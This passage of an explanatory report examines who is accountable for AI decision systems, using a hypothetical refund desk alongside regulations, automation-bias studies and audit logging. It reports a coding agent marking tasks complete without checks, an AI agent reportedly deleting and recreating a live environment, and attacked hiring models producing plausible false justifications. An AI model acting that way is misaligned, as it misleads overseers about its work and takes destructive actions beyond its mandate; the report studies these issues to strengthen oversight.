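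The responsible official would approve the assessment and a summary of how the system meets the directive, then send the summary to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat before the system goes live. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* explains that the aim was to increase and verify compliance. Signing makes it harder for the official to claim ignorance later, but the official also owns the system, so the outside experts would probably do more to catch an understated level.

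The EU AI Act covers the reviewer in most detail. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff in an accountability framework.

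Article 26 does not require a similar framework from the deployer. The vendor of a hiring system has to write down who in its company is responsible for what, but an employer that uses the system to reject candidates can comply by assigning capable overseers, without naming an owner. An employer would be wise to name one anyway, because the overseers cannot decide how many overseers are needed.

The refund desk probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

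**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards and senior management must oversee the risks "with clear accountabilities". They need not set up an AI committee if existing structures provide adequate oversight. This is sensible, since another committee might only make it harder to tell who made a decision.

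The guidelines also apply to individuals lower in the institution. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems that includes the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The duties on oversight and risk management start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle start on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

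The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, which is not specific to AI, followed *Changing Banking for Good* (2013). In that report, a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Regulators now approve each senior manager, and the firm gives the regulators a statement of that manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

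The regulators have to prove that a manager failed to act reasonably. Parliament originally passed a version that made managers prove they had, but repealed it before it took effect. The final version makes it harder to punish a manager for a fault that nobody could reasonably have prevented. It also gives managers a reason to keep evidence of what they did.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. In 2018 the bank had moved its customers' records to a new platform run by a supplier, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed the supplier properly, such as getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a vendor's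 word that its model is ready would be taking a similar risk.

### Many hands

These rules respond to the "problem of many hands", as Thompson called it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which many people build, often with parts made elsewhere. She also warned that people can use the computer as a scapegoat.

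Better records can help where information is missing. It is harder to assign responsibility when everyone knows exactly who did what. When the refund model gradually gained the power to pay refunds by itself, the designer, the manager and the engineer may each have acted reasonably given what they knew. If so, even a complete log would not identify a culprit. The retailer can only solve this in advance, by giving somebody the duty to examine the combined effect of such changes.

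Committees can add to the problem. If five managers vote unanimously to raise the payment limit to €500, each can truthfully say that voting against it would have made no difference. If the change instead requires the consent of both the operations director and the risk analyst, neither can say this, because either could have prevented it. Requiring two signatures can still fail if each person assumes the other checked carefully. The contract should therefore have the analyst sign that the error rate is accurate and the director sign that the possible loss is acceptable.

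### When the work moves outside

Some of the people involved may work for another company. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) proposes a theory of when an organisation can pass responsibility to an outside supplier along with the work. It distinguishes between an interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes them, and an accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are located. AI agents make it easy to move the interface boundary, because they can find outside services and combine them into a workflow, but the accountability boundary may not move with it.

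Two factors determine the outcome in their theory. One is the cost of verifying that an output is correct, complete and defensible. The other is how far responsibility for it can move to another organisation by contract, professional rules or working practice. Together they lead to three strategies:

- Component. If verification is cheap and responsibility can move, an organisation can offer or buy the task as a separate service.
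- Integrated. If verification is expensive or responsibility cannot easily move, the organisation concerned keeps control of the evidence, review and sign-off.
- Dual-track. If a task has separable parts, outside services can do the simple ones while the organisation keeps the accountable core.

At the refund desk, the component strategy suits reading an order number from a photographed label, because a clerk can check the number in seconds and the vendor could agree to pay for errors. But a refund decision takes a clerk about 8 minutes to check, and the customer has a claim against the retailer whatever its contract with the vendor says. The theory therefore predicts a dual-track arrangement, in which the retailer buys the label reader but keeps the review and the final say on refunds.

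Responsibility has several parts, which can be assigned separately. If a vendor agrees to reimburse a retailer for every wrong refund, the vendor bears the financial loss, but the retailer still has to explain the decision to the customer. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has settled part of the question for financial institutions by holding them accountable for AI that third parties develop or run. Cheaper verification would lower a bank's cost of meeting that duty but would not remove it.

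An accountable organisation also needs evidence that the vendor may hold. Canada's 2023 text requires the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. It also requires the vendor to deliver every released version of its software to the department. A company that rents out a language model over the internet is unlikely to hand over a copy, so a department may struggle to meet the second requirement. MAS asks institutions to consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third-party service whose risks they cannot bring within acceptable limits. They can do this only if they have an alternative.

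Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when decision rules move from controlled software into an agent's instructions. For example, a shift supervisor might add a line telling the refund model to give regular customers the benefit of the doubt. The line has no owner, version number or test. After 40 such additions, nobody can be sure that the desk still follows the published returns policy, and somebody has to list, test and reconcile them. To prevent this, the second row of the matrix has the machine learning team make each change and the head of refunds answer for it.

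The theory explains well why a task that is technically easy to outsource may stay in-house. Hydari and Muzaffar derive seven propositions from it and illustrate them with cases from fields such as law, auditing and procurement, but have not tested them against data on what organisations do.

### One name or several?

People do less when they think others will act, which is one argument for naming a single person. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The gap may be much smaller in an office, where people know each other and have job descriptions. Still, five teams could easily see a fault in the refund model and each expect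 another to report it.

A named owner also gives customers, auditors and weekend shift supervisors somebody to contact, and has a personal reason to ask questions before something goes wrong. Most firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the UK regime said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator, but it suggests they noticed some change.

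One argument for sharing responsibility is that a single owner may not know enough to judge every part of the system. The head of refunds may understand customers very well but be unable to judge whether a sample is large enough or a new prompt is safe. Punishing one person can also lead an organisation to replace them without fixing the cause of the error. And if owners expect punishment for every error, they have a reason not to look for errors.

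The most serious objection is that naming someone without giving them authority only determines whom to blame. The matrix above has this fault because it makes the head of refunds accountable for the clerks' decisions but lets the operations director set the number of clerks. If the director refuses to hire when the queue grows, the clerks spend less time on each review and make more mistakes, and the head of refunds has to answer for them. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they have little control over.

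The retailer can fix this by holding whoever makes a decision accountable for its results. The head of refunds should be able to stop the model, refuse a vendor's update, see all the error data and ask for more clerks. If the director turns down the request for clerks, the contract should record the refusal and make the director accountable for the extra mistakes that follow. The head of refunds could also narrow the model's authority, but with too few clerks this would only lengthen the queue, so the power to stop a system is not enough on its own.

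It is probably best to make one person accountable for each decision, with different people for different decisions, while the organisation remains liable for the whole. This keeps most of the benefit of naming a single owner without requiring one manager to understand everything. Regulators followed this pattern in the TSB case, where they punished both the bank and the manager responsible for the supplier. No study cited here compares organisations that name one owner with those that share the role, so the support for this arrangement comes mostly from reasoning and from experience outside AI.

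Because named people go on holiday and change jobs, the contract should also name a deputy and assign ownership to a post as well as to the person who holds it. When the head of refunds leaves, the successor should read the contract and the recent error reports before accepting the role. If nobody has accepted it by an agreed date, the model should go back to recommending refunds, as it does when the contract expires.

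## Are decisions taken where the contract says they are?

Under the sample contract, a clerk decides every refusal. But suppose the retailer's records show that when the model estimates the probability of a valid claim at below 30%, clerks glance at the screen and refuse 99 requests in 100. In practice, the score almost entirely determines the outcome. A ranking has the same effect if people read only the top of the list, and so does a filter that removes cases before anyone sees them.

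### A credit score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

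The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer whose score is too low.

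The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling doesn't turn every score into a decision. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how strongly banks depend on the score. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to Germany, where the court had to decide whether a national exemption allows this kind of scoring.

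A €100 refund probably isn't significant enough for this rule, but the retailer can still use the test, which looks at what happens to people with low scores. High agreement between clerks and the model is only a warning sign, since a good clerk and a good model should often agree. The retailer can measure the model's influence by hiding its recommendation on a random sample of requests. Suppose clerks agree with the model 98% of the time when they see the recommendation. If they agree 97% of the time when it is hidden, it has little influence. If they agree only 80% of the time, it is changing the outcome of about 18 requests in every 100.

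### Candidates whom no recruiter sees

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a municipality considering an AI recruitment tool that interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. They drew the hiring process as a network of steps, each of which turns some information into other information. To find out who rejected a candidate, one traces the steps back from the rejection. If a person performed none of the steps on that path, no person took part in the decision, regardless of the policy.

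They compared three ways of using the same tool to fill senior posts:

| Use of the tool | What it replaces | Who draws up the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The application and the check of mandatory requirements | Recruiters and the hiring manager, who score every remaining candidate themselves and then meet |
| Assessment | Also the separate scores by recruiters and the manager | The same people at the same meeting, but working from the tool's ranking |
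| Full | Also the meeting | The tool, through a cut-off in the ranking |

With 200 applicants and a cut-off after the top 20, full use would exclude 180 people before any recruiter or manager had considered them. The manager would still choose among the other 20 but could not reinstate any of the 180. The tool's accuracy and fairness scores would be identical in all three arrangements, so the municipality can't use them to determine who is deciding.

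Nobody at the municipality would see the excluded candidates. Brännström and colleagues conclude that no human assessor sees them, which is slightly too strong because the vendor has people score a minority of the interviews. The ranked list doesn't show which scores came from people, so recruiters may mistake a person's score for a machine's.

The middle arrangement is the easiest to misdescribe. The same people still meet, but they no longer arrive with their own opinions of the candidates. They can accept the ranking effortlessly, but to depart from it they have to read the candidates' detailed scores.

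*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), by the same researchers, covers the municipality's recruitment for jobs with many applicants. In one arrangement, recruiters would see the tool's scores beside their own assessments, with no rule for weighing the two. They can open individual answers but cannot change a score, so disagreeing takes much more work than agreeing. The vendor states that the tool is only meant to support recruiters. The researchers note that this promotes human oversight but also lets the vendor pass on responsibility for the outcome.

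These studies rest on documents, a demonstration and interviews, and nobody watched recruiters work under the different arrangements. The method can show that a person had no opportunity to decide, but not how often people would use that opportunity if they had it. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the municipality's assessment. Three months after the assessment, staff reported that the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines to its hiring process.

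The refund desk could trace its refusals in the same way. Suppose the online form doesn't accept requests made more than 30 days after delivery. The form then refuses refunds, although the contract lets only clerks refuse them and doesn't mention the form.

### What people do with a recommendation

When a person does see the case, they may still rely on the machine instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias and distinguish errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, from errors of commission, where people follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

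*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and reporting their position. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

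Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so a warning that "the model can make mistakes" is unlikely to protect the refund desk.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A retailer that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and could miss that its clerks had become much worse at catching the model's errors.

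Adding a second person may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made errors of omission and errors of commission as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced only the errors of commission.

Some forms of accountability reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for speed or for the tracking task did not have the same benefit. This matters at a refund desk with an hourly target, because the target makes clerks accountable for speed.

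*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) similarly links a sense of accountability to more checking and fewer errors. But careful people may simply feel more accountable, so these comparisons don't show that an employer can produce the same effect by putting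 a clerk's name in a log.

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the problem seen with cockpit aids also occurs with modern AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The experimenters assigned the recommendations, so the study gives good evidence that the recommendations caused the change. It can't show what recruiters would do when they have to work with the person they hire.

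Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors trained in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout and scored 84.9% on average. The other group received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%, even though the doctors were free to ignore it. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it is evidence against relying on training alone.

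### Approval in bulk

The best-known report of mass approval in business concerns the US health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) described a system that flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 40,000 hours at the refund desk's 8 minutes per request.

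Cigna disputed the account. It said the system was a simple tool for matching codes, did not use AI and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked. The average time of 1.2 seconds is too short to open a medical file, so it is strong evidence that most of these signatures did not follow an individual review of the records, although an average can't show what a doctor considered in a particular case.

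Reviewers can also switch off the approval step themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic reads this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible and may be an improvement, since a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day probably isn't reading much. But the data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. They also compare people who kept using the product with newcomers, some of whom will have since given it up. The data do show that the switch point can move a long way without anyone rewriting a contract.

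### Vague orders

Decisions can also move when a manager gives instructions to a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and were paid more for higher numbers. About 5% lied when they reported the rolls themselves.

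Other participants had a machine report for them. About a quarter cheated when they had to write explicit rules for it. More than 84% cheated when they only had to choose a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get dishonest reports without asking for them.

Participants were assigned to these arrangements at random, so the interface probably caused the difference. The percentages may not carry over to a business, because the stakes were small and no customers were involved, but the mechanism could. A manager who would never tell a clerk to stall valid claims might tell the refund model to "keep costs down", and the model might then ask thousands of customers for unnecessary photographs. An interface contract should require the manager to state which requests need a photograph and why.

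### Who gets the blame, and what gets excused

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for people in the position of the head of refunds, who could be blamed for mistakes caused by a shortage of clerks. Such a person protects the technological system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to handle a situation they had rarely practised.

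Elish's argument comes from case histories, which can't show how common the pattern is. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) offers some experimental support. It found that outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate how much a user contributed to a result. They may then blame the user for a bad outcome even when the user was right to trust the system.

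*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies then do harm, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 15% of valid claims. The retailer might refuse to let it decide alone but accept it "with a clerk in the loop", even though nobody has checked whether the clerks catch those errors.

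Green would require a public agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. The evidence requirement, at least, seems right for refunds too. Failing to meet it doesn't by itself justify removing the reviewers, because clerks who catch only half of the model's errors still stop that half.

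### When review helps

People and AI systems can work well together, as the radiologists in the MASAI trial did when they found more cancers without more false alarms. The difficulty is to specify what reviewers need. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Their framework has five preconditions, which the refund desk could fail in quite ordinary ways:

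| Precondition | A failure at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The clerk sees the model's score but not the delivery record |
| The reviewer can detect it | The record is there, but behind two other screens |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The clerk takes a blank field as proof that a parcel never came back |
| The reviewer is able to act | The clerk needs a supervisor's permission to disagree, or would miss the hourly target |
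| The intervention is feasible | The bank has already sent the money |

Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single cases from oversight of the system over time. A clerk who handles 52 requests a day can't see that the model is slowly getting worse at one kind of claim, so somebody else has to look at the totals. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. A retailer that only retrains its clerks would leave the other two causes in place.

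The framework came out of a research seminar, and its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify the risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other, which is evidence that the framework helps people ask useful questions. Nobody has yet tested whether organisations that meet all five preconditions catch more errors.

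For a contract, this means that clerks need enough time for each case, a source of information other than the model, and the power to refuse without a penalty. The retailer also has to measure whether their interventions are any good, and for that it needs more than the override rate. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, 60 of which are wrong, and each team overrides 60:

| | Team A | Team B |
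|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 15 | 50 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 90 | 20 |

Both teams have an override rate of 6%. Team B removes two thirds of the errors, while Team A leaves the retailer with more errors than it would have had without any review.

### Testing the reviewers

To fill in such a table, the retailer needs cases with known answers. It can borrow Skitka's method and plant them. The sample contract could gain a twelfth clause:

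12. Test of review. Each day the risk analyst adds seven requests with known answers to the clerks' queue. Clerks know that tests take place but not which requests are tests. The payment program never pays a test request. If clerks accept more than 20% of wrong recommendations over four weeks, their screens will hide the model's view until they have recorded their own.

Seven test requests take 56 minutes to review, which just fits into the hour that the 23 clerks have to spare. The analyst can build them from old requests that two clerks and a supervisor have already settled, with the customers' details changed. Each test request then appears with a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none, chosen at random. The requests with no recommendation show how clerks perform without help.

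Suppose clerks decide 4% of the test requests wrongly when they see no recommendation, 1% when they see a correct one and 25% when they see a wrong one. If the model is wrong on a share *q* of the requests that reach the clerks, their overall error rate with recommendations is

1% × (1 − *q*) + 25% × *q*,

which is lower than 4% only if *q* is below 12.5%. But requests reach the clerks mainly because the model is unsure of them. If it is wrong on 20% of them, clerks who see its recommendations make mistakes on 5.8% of requests, or about 70 a day instead of 48. The retailer would do better to hide the recommendations on these requests, even if they would help on easier ones.

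The desk can still show the probability that clause 5 requires, but only after the clerk has recorded a first decision. If the two disagree, the clerk reconsiders. This takes longer, and a clerk in a hurry may enter a careless first decision, so the analyst should test this arrangement too.

Four weeks of testing produce 196 cases, or about 65 of each version. If clerks accept 16 of 65 wrong recommendations, the true rate is probably between 16% and 36%. This sample is large enough to reveal a serious problem, but the retailer would need several months to tell a 1% error rate from a 4% one. The retailer also can't use the results to rank individual clerks, who would each have seen fewer than three wrong recommendations. Punishing a clerk for missing one would be unfair and would encourage the others to spend their time trying to spot the tests.

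Clerks take more care over a request they recognise as a test, so planted requests have to look like ordinary ones. Seven among 1,200 are too few to change what clerks expect. But they can only contain mistakes the analyst has thought of, so a good result is weak evidence that clerks would catch an unfamiliar fraud. The analyst should also plant wrong payments in the weekly sample of 500, because the contract's 1% limit means little if the clerks who recheck the sample miss half the mistakes.

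The power to stop the system needs a separate test. On a quiet Sunday, the risk analyst could tell the shift supervisor that the model is paying the wrong customers and time how long the payments take to stop. If the supervisor first spends 40 minutes trying to reach the head of refunds, clause 6 does not yet match how the desk works.

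## What can be reconstructed afterwards?

Suppose that in June a customer complains about a refund for a pair of boots, which cost €84. A clerk refused it on 14 March and has since left. Clause 9 of the sample contract requires some records, but an auditor who wants to reconstruct the decision needs all of these:

| What the auditor needs | What the desk recorded for the boots |
|---|---|
| Contract version | Version 4, with a threshold of 93.5% |
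| Model and prompt version | Model version 7, prompt 12 |
| Inputs | The order record, the customer's message, and the delivery record as it stood at 10:02, with no return scanned |
| Output | An 88% probability that a refund was due |
| Switch-point rule applied | Clause 4: probability below the threshold |
| Evidence shown to the reviewer | The message, the order record, the 10:02 copy of the delivery record, and the 88% |
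| Reviewer's action and time | The clerk opened the request at 10:33 and refused it at 10:40 |
| Approval | The operations director approved version 7 with prompt 11 on 2 March; the head of refunds approved prompt 12 on 9 March |

The warehouse's records show that it scanned the returned boots at 10:20, so the retailer already owed the customer a refund when the clerk refused it. The model followed the contract, since no scan existed at 10:02 and 88% is below the threshold. The clerk judged the evidence on the screen, but the screen still showed the 10:02 copy, which was 38 minutes old when the clerk refused the refund. Clause 2 stops the model from using a delivery record more than 15 minutes old, but nobody had set a limit for the clerk's screen. The retailer should pay the customer and correct the contract.

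Suppose the desk had not recorded what evidence the reviewer was shown. The auditor would find a scan at 10:20 and a refusal at 10:40, and would probably conclude that the clerk had overlooked the scan. Nobody could establish whether the clerk had a chance to see it.

Without a record of the approval, the auditor would know that prompt 12 was running but not whether anyone had authorised it. This matters if the new prompt lowered the model's estimate. If the vendor still offers version 7, the auditor can test this by running the same inputs with prompt 11 several times, since the model's output can vary. If the model usually gives 95% with prompt 11, it would have paid the refund itself, and the change of prompt is part of the reason the customer lost the money.

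### Authority and explanations

An action log typically lists an account, an action and a time. This shows that the software accepted the action, which it does whenever the account has permission. An account often has permission to do more than the model is authorised to do. If an engineer raises the payment limit to €500 for a test and forgets to lower it, a €300 payment by the model will look like any other in the log. To find out whether the model was authorised to make it, the auditor has to compare it with the contract and the approval in force that day. The retailer therefore has to keep dated copies of old versions of both.

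According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, companies often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. The IAPP would rather see them name the reviewer, specify what that person could decide, what triggered an intervention and how issues were escalated, and keep a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The auditor could also ask the model why it gave 88%, but a language model has no memory of the calculation it made in March. It would write a new explanation from whatever the auditor supplied, and that explanation could be plausible but false, like the justifications that attacked hiring models gave in the tests by Roy and colleagues. An explanation stored at the time is somewhat more useful, because it shows what the clerk may have read. If it mentions a missing scan, the auditor can confirm this from the inputs.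 The auditor would have to add a scan to the inputs and run the model again to find out whether the missing scan affected the estimate.

### When agents report their own work

An agent's report that it has finished a job is also only a claim. In *Soei*, Intel employees Khan and K S (2026) propose a system that stores such claims separately from the evidence for them. They built a prototype and tried it on 45 sessions in which one of them had used a coding agent for real work between April and October 2026.

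The agent edited code in 893 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of these episodes (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any check after the last edit. A check means that something ran, such as a test or the edited program. The agent also marked 322 tasks as completed after editing, and 186 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. The prototype can't detect whether a check passed, so even fewer of these claims may have had good evidence behind them.

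These figures depend on what counts as a check. The first version of the prototype's rules put the share of unchecked episodes at 42.1%, partly because it did not count build commands and quick import tests as checks. An auditor at the refund desk would similarly have to decide whether a clerk who opened a delivery record for two seconds had checked it.

Khan and K S also tried to identify when one session had built on another's work. In 24 pairs of sessions, the later one read a file that the earlier one had been the last to change. A rule that linked sessions if one started within ten minutes of another's end found only six of those pairs, because the typical gap between writing a file and reading it was 8.8 days. An auditor therefore has to trace the file rather than rely on timing. Khan and K S identified files by location, not content, which may have produced some false links. Their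 highest grade of evidence for a handover is an explicit receipt from the recipient, but none of the sessions contained one. At the refund desk, the payment program could return a receipt identifying the approval it had relied on.

Soei treats a requested action as only proposed until the tool confirms it. Of 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 had no confirmed success, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as done. A refund log also needs to separate requests from confirmations, since an instruction to pay €84 does not prove that the bank paid it.

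To make tampering visible, Soei gives each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Khan and K S changed one entry in the middle of a ledger of 42,398 events, and the prototype detected it. But a person who can rewrite the whole ledger can also recalculate every hash. The retailer could guard against this by giving the latest hash each day to someone outside the team that runs the system. A hash chain also can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

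All of this evidence comes from one developer and one product, and the developer audited the prototype's classifications himself. Khan and K S call it a pilot and have yet to test whether supervisors who see the evidence accept fewer false claims.

### Legal duties and internal audits

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as its other high-risk duties. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use.

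The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Under the Act, financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

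The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months. If the refund desk were high-risk and its logs were kept for only six months, the company could use them to answer a complaint about the boots in June but not in November. The rule is also weak because it covers only logs "under their control". A company that rents a model over the internet may control only a few of the logs and would have to obtain the rest through its contract with the vendor.

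Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from camera footage. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, the article describes what the logs should make possible but lists no fields, so an employer's logs could omit what the recruiter saw.

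Technical standards may supply the missing detail. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that an international logging standard had reached its final draft. The European draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment on 28 May. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it covers how to identify which events to log and which of them deployers need for monitoring.

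Somebody also has to examine the records. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company could audit its own AI systems before release, using staff from outside the team that builds them. The auditors settle the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents and test the system. They then compare the results with the company's principles and decide what needs fixing. They keep their findings in a "design history file", an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices. The paper illustrates the process with a hypothetical company.

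Such a file could show the auditor why the operations director thought version 7 was fit to use, but it would contain nothing about the boots, because the audit ended before release. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, wanted audits to continue while a system is in use, since its behaviour can change. They also wanted auditors to work outside the normal chain of command and to ensure there is enough documentation to answer later inquiries. Parts of this have since entered official guidance and law, including the US bank guidance and the audit requirement in Illinois.

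### Knight Capital, Amazon and a Medicare portal

Knight Capital, the trading firm that made its losses worse with a hasty rollback, left enough records for outsiders to explain its failure in detail. The software involved was not AI. On the morning of 1 August 2012, customer orders activated an old program that was still on one of Knight's eight servers. A technician had installed new code on the other seven shortly before, but missed that one. The old program kept sending orders to the market, and within about 45 minutes Knight had made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million.

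The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained this in a 2013 order and fined Knight $12 million. The records showed which server lacked the new code and that no second person had checked the installation. The investigators also found that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check, so the firm, and not just one technician, was responsible for its absence. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old program. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts or made anyone responsible for reading them, and nobody acted on them.

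The disputes about Amazon's outages are harder to settle, because outsiders have only competing accounts of what the company's records contain. One concerns a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four sources told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* distinguishes this event from a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon attributed to a bug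 in its automation software.

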